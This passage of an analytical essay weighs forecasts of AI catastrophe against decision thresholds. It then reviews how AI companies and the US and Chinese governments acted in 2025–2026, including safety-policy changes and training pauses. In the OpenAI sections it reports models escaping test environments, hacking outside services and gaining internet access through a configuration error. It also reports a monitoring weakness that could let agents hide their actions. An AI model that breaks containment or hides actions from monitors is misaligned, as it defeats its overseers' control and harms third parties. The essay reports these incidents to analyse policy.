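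Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. It may, but AI Impacts could hardly measure opinion about extinction without mentioning it. Letting researchers name their own worries is a better test. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about deepfakes.

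### Specialists and superforecasters

AI researchers may not be good at forecasting, despite their knowledge of AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, held a tournament that brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on questions about politics and economics. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their median forecasts for 2100.

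| Event | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument had not resolved their disagreement. Some participants complained that others made little effort, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent.

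The sceptics and the concerned group looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them. They disagreed much less about the longer term. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, including extinction or large falls in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon powerful AI will come and how well people will adapt to it.

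The definition of catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse lasting a million years, but not a future in which AI permanently took control while people and the economy survived. AI Impacts counts that kind of disempowerment, which may be one reason its figures are higher.

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The tournament's superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and its specialists 8.6 per cent. Both groups had expected slower progress, which weakens any low estimate of extinction that assumes AGI is far off, but doesn't show that the specialists are right about what AGI would do.

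### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the panel's forecasts mostly fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about harm. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates of the chance that AI will cause more than 10 per cent of the world's people to die within a five-year period, assuming either slow or rapid progress up to 2030. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians without either assumption.

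| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, so the experts' 10 per cent is the closest of these figures to q. But it also covers harm from every AI built later in the century.

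The superforecasters' 2.4 per cent is close to the 2.13 per cent from 2022. The experts' figure is much lower than the tournament specialists' 12 per cent, but they were different people, so the gap between experts and superforecasters may have narrowed without anyone changing their mind.

Forecasters think smaller disasters are far more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. In another study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. These estimates aren't directly comparable with the panel's 0.3 per cent by 2030, because the study counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion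 as catastrophic, while the panel's question required some 800 million deaths.

### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write *AI Snake Oil*, object to using such numbers in policy because people arrive at them by personal judgement. An insurer can work out the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, and astronomers can use the laws of motion to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the earth. People forecasting an AGI catastrophe have no comparable record or theory to work from. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on their judgement makes a guess look like a measurement.

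They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions says much about rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance of happening this decade, and another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance. If none happens, that favours the second forecaster by only about 1.6 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that events settled fairly soon, and nobody has been able to test them on the year 2100. (Narayanan is also a co-author of the paper by Murphy and colleagues, whose panel answers many questions that events will settle much sooner.)

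People who give a number may still doubt that anyone knows how to estimate the risk. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed a reasonable estimate. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

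Tokson replies that regulators have to decide without good numbers all the time, and Price says the same of engineers. A government that allows AGI because the estimates are unreliable is still acting as if q were below the break-even probability. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments chose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. That is good advice about inexpensive tests and accident reporting, but it is less helpful for deciding on a delay with serious downsides, which makes sense only on some estimates.

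Another reply, from a reader of Hanania's article, is that policy should be much the same whether the chance of extinction is 2 per cent or 17 per cent. Whether that is right depends on how bad extinction would be compared with how good success would be.

### The estimates beside the thresholds

The table treats each published estimate as if it were q and compares it with two break-even probabilities. The break-even probability is 10 per cent if a catastrophe would be 9 times as bad as success would be good, and 1 per cent if it would be 99 times as bad. Holding back here means giving up AGI permanently, which takes a higher q to justify than a short delay does.

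| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Threshold of 10% | Threshold of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group in the follow-up study | 20% | Hold back | Hold back |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | On the line | Hold back |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 10% | On the line | Hold back |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Build | Hold back |
| Panel experts, 2026, no assumption | 5% | Build | Hold back |
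| Tournament specialists, extinction | 3% | Build | Hold back |
| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | 2.4% | Build | Hold back |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | Build | Build |
| Sceptical group in the follow-up study | 0.12% | Build | Build |

The reader's 2 and 17 per cent lead to the same choice at a threshold of 1 per cent, but not at 10 per cent. The person who thinks catastrophe is less likely may even be the more cautious one. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 2.4 per cent and thinks catastrophe would be 99 times as bad should hold back, while someone who accepts the panel experts' 5 per cent and thinks it would be 9 times as bad should build. They choose differently because they disagree about how bad catastrophe would be, and arguing about q might not reveal that.

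Whether the estimated risk exceeds the 10 per cent threshold depends largely on which average is used. An outsider who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, and the researchers' mean in 2024 was 18.3 per cent, well above the threshold. But in 2023 the mean was 16.2 per cent under one wording of AI Impacts' question and 9 per cent under another, so the decision whether to build would have depended on the wording.

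None of these figures is exactly q, and the differences can matter. The tournament superforecasters' 0.38 per cent includes the chance that nobody builds AGI this century. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they gave AGI only a 13 per cent chance of arriving by 2070. If they had given it a 25 per cent chance by 2100 (an invented figure), and all the danger came from AGI, their q would be about 1.5 per cent, which is above the lower threshold. Some forecasters may also have given low estimates because they expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous, and those estimates would be no argument against the restrictions.

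The estimates also need a correction in the other direction, because the panel asked about the death of a tenth of humanity, which is a much smaller loss than extinction for anyone who cares about future generations. Someone who thinks extinction would be 99 times as bad as success would be good might think this loss only 9 times as bad. They should then compare most of the superforecasters' 2.4 per cent with the 10 per cent threshold, not the 1 per cent one.

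### What researchers and the public want

Despite worry about extinction, AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Some 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. A much larger share, 72 per cent, wanted society to prioritise safety research more. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Slowing the most advanced systems is a narrower proposal than slowing AI as a whole, so the two results don't show that opinion has shifted.

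The American public is gloomier than experts about AI in general. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports on an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In that poll, 53 per cent said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent said the same about AI becoming too advanced for people to control.

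The 53 per cent is the share of people who chose one of two phrases, so it is not a value of q. "Somewhat likely" could mean 10 per cent to one person and 60 per cent to another. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who had to give numbers, put the chance of an AI-driven event killing 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 35 per cent. The samples and time periods differ, but it is hard to believe that most Americans think human extinction is more likely than that.

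Polls are better evidence of what voters would accept. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an American group, in which 83 per cent of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing it down. That figure combines two policies, and someone who wants labels on deepfakes may not want a pause. Another result is more relevant to the race argument. In the same survey, 65 per cent thought American companies should pace their work even if China did not agree to do the same. People may feel differently once a Chinese company takes the lead, but for now an American government that held back alone might have more public support than the race argument suggests.

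## Observed conduct: what AI developers and governments have done

Voters may favour restraint, but a few companies and two governments make most of the decisions about how fast to build AGI. The table sorts some of their decisions from 2025 and 2026 by whether we would expect them in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side races no matter what the others do.

| Conduct that a prisoner's dilemma predicts | Conduct that it does not obviously predict |
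|---|---|
| OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system (April 2025) | Anthropic promises to delay its models if all its rivals are careful (February 2026) |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause if it lacks adequate safeguards (February 2026) | OpenAI twice stops part of its training (summer and September 2026) |
| President Trump resists new limits on AI because he wants to keep the American lead (September 2026) | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI say the industry should slow down (September 2026) |
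| The United States tightens its restrictions on advanced chips (November 2026) | The United States and China agree to warn each other of AI incidents (September 2026) |

On a closer look, several of the entries on the right are compatible with a race.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026.

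Anthropic blames a "collective action problem" in the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is very close to the race argument, applied by a company in the race to itself. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

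But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it described had not arisen. It changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do, and in a stag hunt such expectations alone can start a race.

Besides rivalry, Anthropic (2026) attributes the change to a political climate hostile to regulation and to tests that could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but as in the laboratory games with an uncertain threshold, this is hard to achieve when nobody knows where the threshold is.

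Some of the protections were also more than any one company could achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible". A developer without rivals would have faced the same obstacle, but it could have waited until the standard became possible. We can't observe what Anthropic would have promised without rivals, so we can't determine from its policy how much of the change was due to competition.

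Anthropic replaced the old commitment with three promises that depend on its competitors. The promises don't cover the case in the last row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that it is well ahead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
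| A competitor has a better protection that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

Aschenbrenner recommends the first promise, which is to spend a lead on safety. The second describes how a player in a stag hunt should behave. If every developer made the second promise, they would have to stay careful if they all already were, but none would have to change if they were all careless. The promise can therefore help keep a safe situation safe, but it can't help create one.

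The promise is also hard to trigger. If Anthropic had five leading competitors and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be only 59 per cent. The promise does not cover a close race with a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the formal models.

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its safety policy depend on what rivals did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would announce any such change publicly. The case for this policy is fair when the danger is misuse, because once one company's system will help people build a weapon, another system's refusal to help protects far fewer people. The case is weaker for misalignment, because a second unsafe AGI brings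 its own chance of catastrophe.

According to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. This criticism is partly right, because a promise to pause is useful to others only if they believe the company will keep it even when doing so puts the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic dropped its promise before that happened. The replacement may not be stable either. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4, the fourth revision in less than five months, although it still had an appendix on competitors.

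In Anthropic's defence, it says it rejected the option of keeping the promise on paper by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It also says it adopted a stricter set of protections on its own in May 2025, at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly similar policies within months of its first one. This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, and the other companies might have written such policies anyway. But it fits the experimental finding that players copy a rival's caution as well as its recklessness, and it suggests that competition doesn't remove inexpensive precautions.

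### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI also had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause, made in response, in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold after that.

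The pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October.

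OpenAI may have begun its pauses in response to the incidents themselves, to avoid regulation, to protect its business, to show rivals that it would slow down if they did, or for some other reason.

The timing best supports the first explanation. Each pause followed an incident and ended, at least for most of the work, once OpenAI believed it had made the necessary repairs. If OpenAI had been offering its rivals a bargain, it would probably have asked for something in return, such as a matching pause, but its August announcement contains no such request.

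Fear of regulation is hard to separate from concern about the incidents, because the incidents caused both. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI and its rivals faced more scrutiny after models escaped their safeguards. A pause after an incident that no outsider knew about would be better evidence of concern about safety, but outsiders would probably not hear about the pause either.

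OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. After a break-in by its models, OpenAI may lose customers or face lawsuits while its rivals are unharmed, whereas the catastrophe in Tan's model of the race is shared. OpenAI's private loss works like the deposit in Tan's liability scheme. A company that cared only about winning might therefore pause after such an incident, so the pauses do not show that OpenAI would give up a lead to prevent a shared harm.

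The pauses were also short. Together they lasted 25 days, little more than a quarter of a three-month lead. A company can pause for that long without expecting a rival to overtake it. A pause that let a rival take the lead would be much stronger evidence against the race models.

Still, the pauses show that a company can slow down alone without regulation, contrary to a common claim. Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested this was impossible. Six months later OpenAI did it, which it said involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it checked. If all of a company's models needed such monitoring, the same computers could do about a sixth less work. Safety does slow development, as the race models assume, but OpenAI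 accepted this without a treaty or a matching promise from its rivals.

### What outsiders could see

Almost everything known about the length and scope of the pauses comes from OpenAI. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That 22-day delay was twice as long as the pause itself. A rival that meant to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on its announcements, would have waited three weeks too long and would have less reason to wait the next time.

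On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found during a pilot review. One weakness could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The review shows that outsiders with access can find problems a company has missed. A government deciding whether training was safe to resume would want outsiders to check the repairs as well.

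### Surprises

The incidents surprised OpenAI. In August it announced stronger barriers between its models and the internet, but the next month a model got through because of a configuration error. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet.

This is some of the best evidence that developers' estimates of danger are incomplete. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. That was a reasonable use of limited resources, but it depended on OpenAI knowing where the danger was. The record since then suggests that a developer should expect further surprises from systems of this kind, even after it has fixed every fault it knows about.

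Like other near misses, the incidents are weaker evidence about q, because people recovered from all of them.

The second pause also shows how waiting can have option value. OpenAI used the time to search for flaws and found some before it resumed training. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding what they were doing. That is reassuring about the routes its agents tried, but a more capable model might try others.

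### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that better safety work is no longer enough and that the whole industry must improve its models more slowly so that safety work can catch up (Amodei, 2026). He does not want developers to stop, because he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and worries that authoritarian governments would build it if companies like his did not.

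Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the plan. First, independent evaluators would have the same access to a company's systems as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. The third and hardest step would be to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

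Amodei's essay is consistent with Anthropic's February policy, though it may look like a reversal. In both cases Anthropic was willing to slow down with others but unwilling to promise to do so alone. The one step it took by itself does little to slow its research. This is sensible behaviour for a player in a stag hunt who does not yet trust the others, because evaluators could give rivals a reason to believe a later promise. But a company that did not intend to slow down could make the same offer. How the companies respond to the second step will be a better test of their intentions.

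OpenAI's quick reply is encouraging, but it is only one company matching one pledge. Most of the evidence that AI developers might cooperate comes from decisions by Altman and Amodei, so the prospects for cooperation could change if either of them changes his mind or stops leading his company.

Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay in three words. He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented OpenAI's incidents, which happened during testing and research. Rivals would also find it harder to see how far ahead a company was.

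Some commentators suspect a commercial motive. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft documents for a possible stock-market listing, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Telling investors that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous may be good advertising. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, and he thinks China is too far behind to benefit from an American slowdown. The two leading companies would lose little if everyone slowed down at once, and might keep their lead for longer.

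These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't make the proposal a bad one. In the formal models, a developer with a comfortable lead also has more room to be careful, so a slowdown that is good for everyone else may be in its own interest too. It matters more whether outsiders can check that the leaders have really slowed down. If only the weaker companies had to stop, the suspicion that this was a way to exclude competitors would be much stronger.

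Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, left Anthropic before his stock options vested. According to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, he wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Giving up his options makes his sincerity harder to doubt, though it doesn't show that he is right about the danger.

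Some people want to stop AGI development entirely, and their best argument is that slowing down helps only if developers use the extra time to make AGI safe. If q would still be above the break-even probability after ten more years of work, a slower pace would only postpone the catastrophe. The pauses are weak evidence against this argument, because a company can repair its test environments in 11 days without learning how to make a superintelligent system behave as intended. But a permanent ban would need the agreement of governments that have not yet accepted even a slowdown. Slower progress might also make a later ban more practical if it gave people time to build reliable monitoring.

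Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers can change the chance of an AI disaster by training and testing their systems carefully. He is replying to people who see building AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Developers can also change the odds in the race models, but those models include a reason why developers might choose to do too little.

Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that running a company carefully can make the risk small enough. He also objects to what Anthropic calls a race to the top, in which it competes commercially while setting an example of safer practices that others copy. Amodei says this works partly through recruitment, and that companies became much more interested in a practice after several people who had turned them down said it was why they chose Anthropic. Zvi thinks Anthropic's racing also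 encourages others to race, and that the practices it encourages are still far from adequate.

He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, and says Amodei accepts this. If Anthropic can spread good practices without leading, it needs some other reason to stay at the front, such as a belief that whoever got there first instead would be less careful.

### Washington and Beijing

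Amodei's third step depends on governments. So far, the American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk but not to slow down. After President Trump met President Xi in Washington in September 2026, the two countries announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The official statements appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese statement refers only to AI.

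Two countries would benefit from a channel for reporting incidents even if both intended to race as fast as they could, because it makes them less likely to start a war over an accident that one mistakes for an attack. The channel doesn't reduce the reward for reaching AGI first, so the agreement is weak evidence that the two governments are in a stag hunt over the speed of AI development.

Both governments have also acted as if restraint might help the other side. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, at the time of the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and also quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's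 AI development. In a stag hunt, two sides that would both prefer to slow down can still end up racing if each sees a call for caution as a trick.

The talks were due to continue by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

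Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day, Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue that month.

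Xi's appeal sounds more cautious than Trump's speech, but China is behind the United States and gains from anything that slows the country ahead, so it can call for restraint while giving up little. China would give better evidence of its intentions if it limited its own most advanced developers and kept that limit while it was catching up.

The American chip restrictions may lengthen the American lead, which would give American companies more time for safety work. But a government that opposes new limits on AI has no obvious way to make companies use the time for safety, and China may see the restrictions as a reason to race harder.

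Exchanging testing methods could be more useful than the incident-reporting channel, because rivals that agree about the danger have more reason to expect restraint from each other. It could also help Anthropic's conditional promise take effect. That promise requires strong evidence about every leading competitor, so one Chinese company with a comparable model and unknown safeguards would prevent it from applying.
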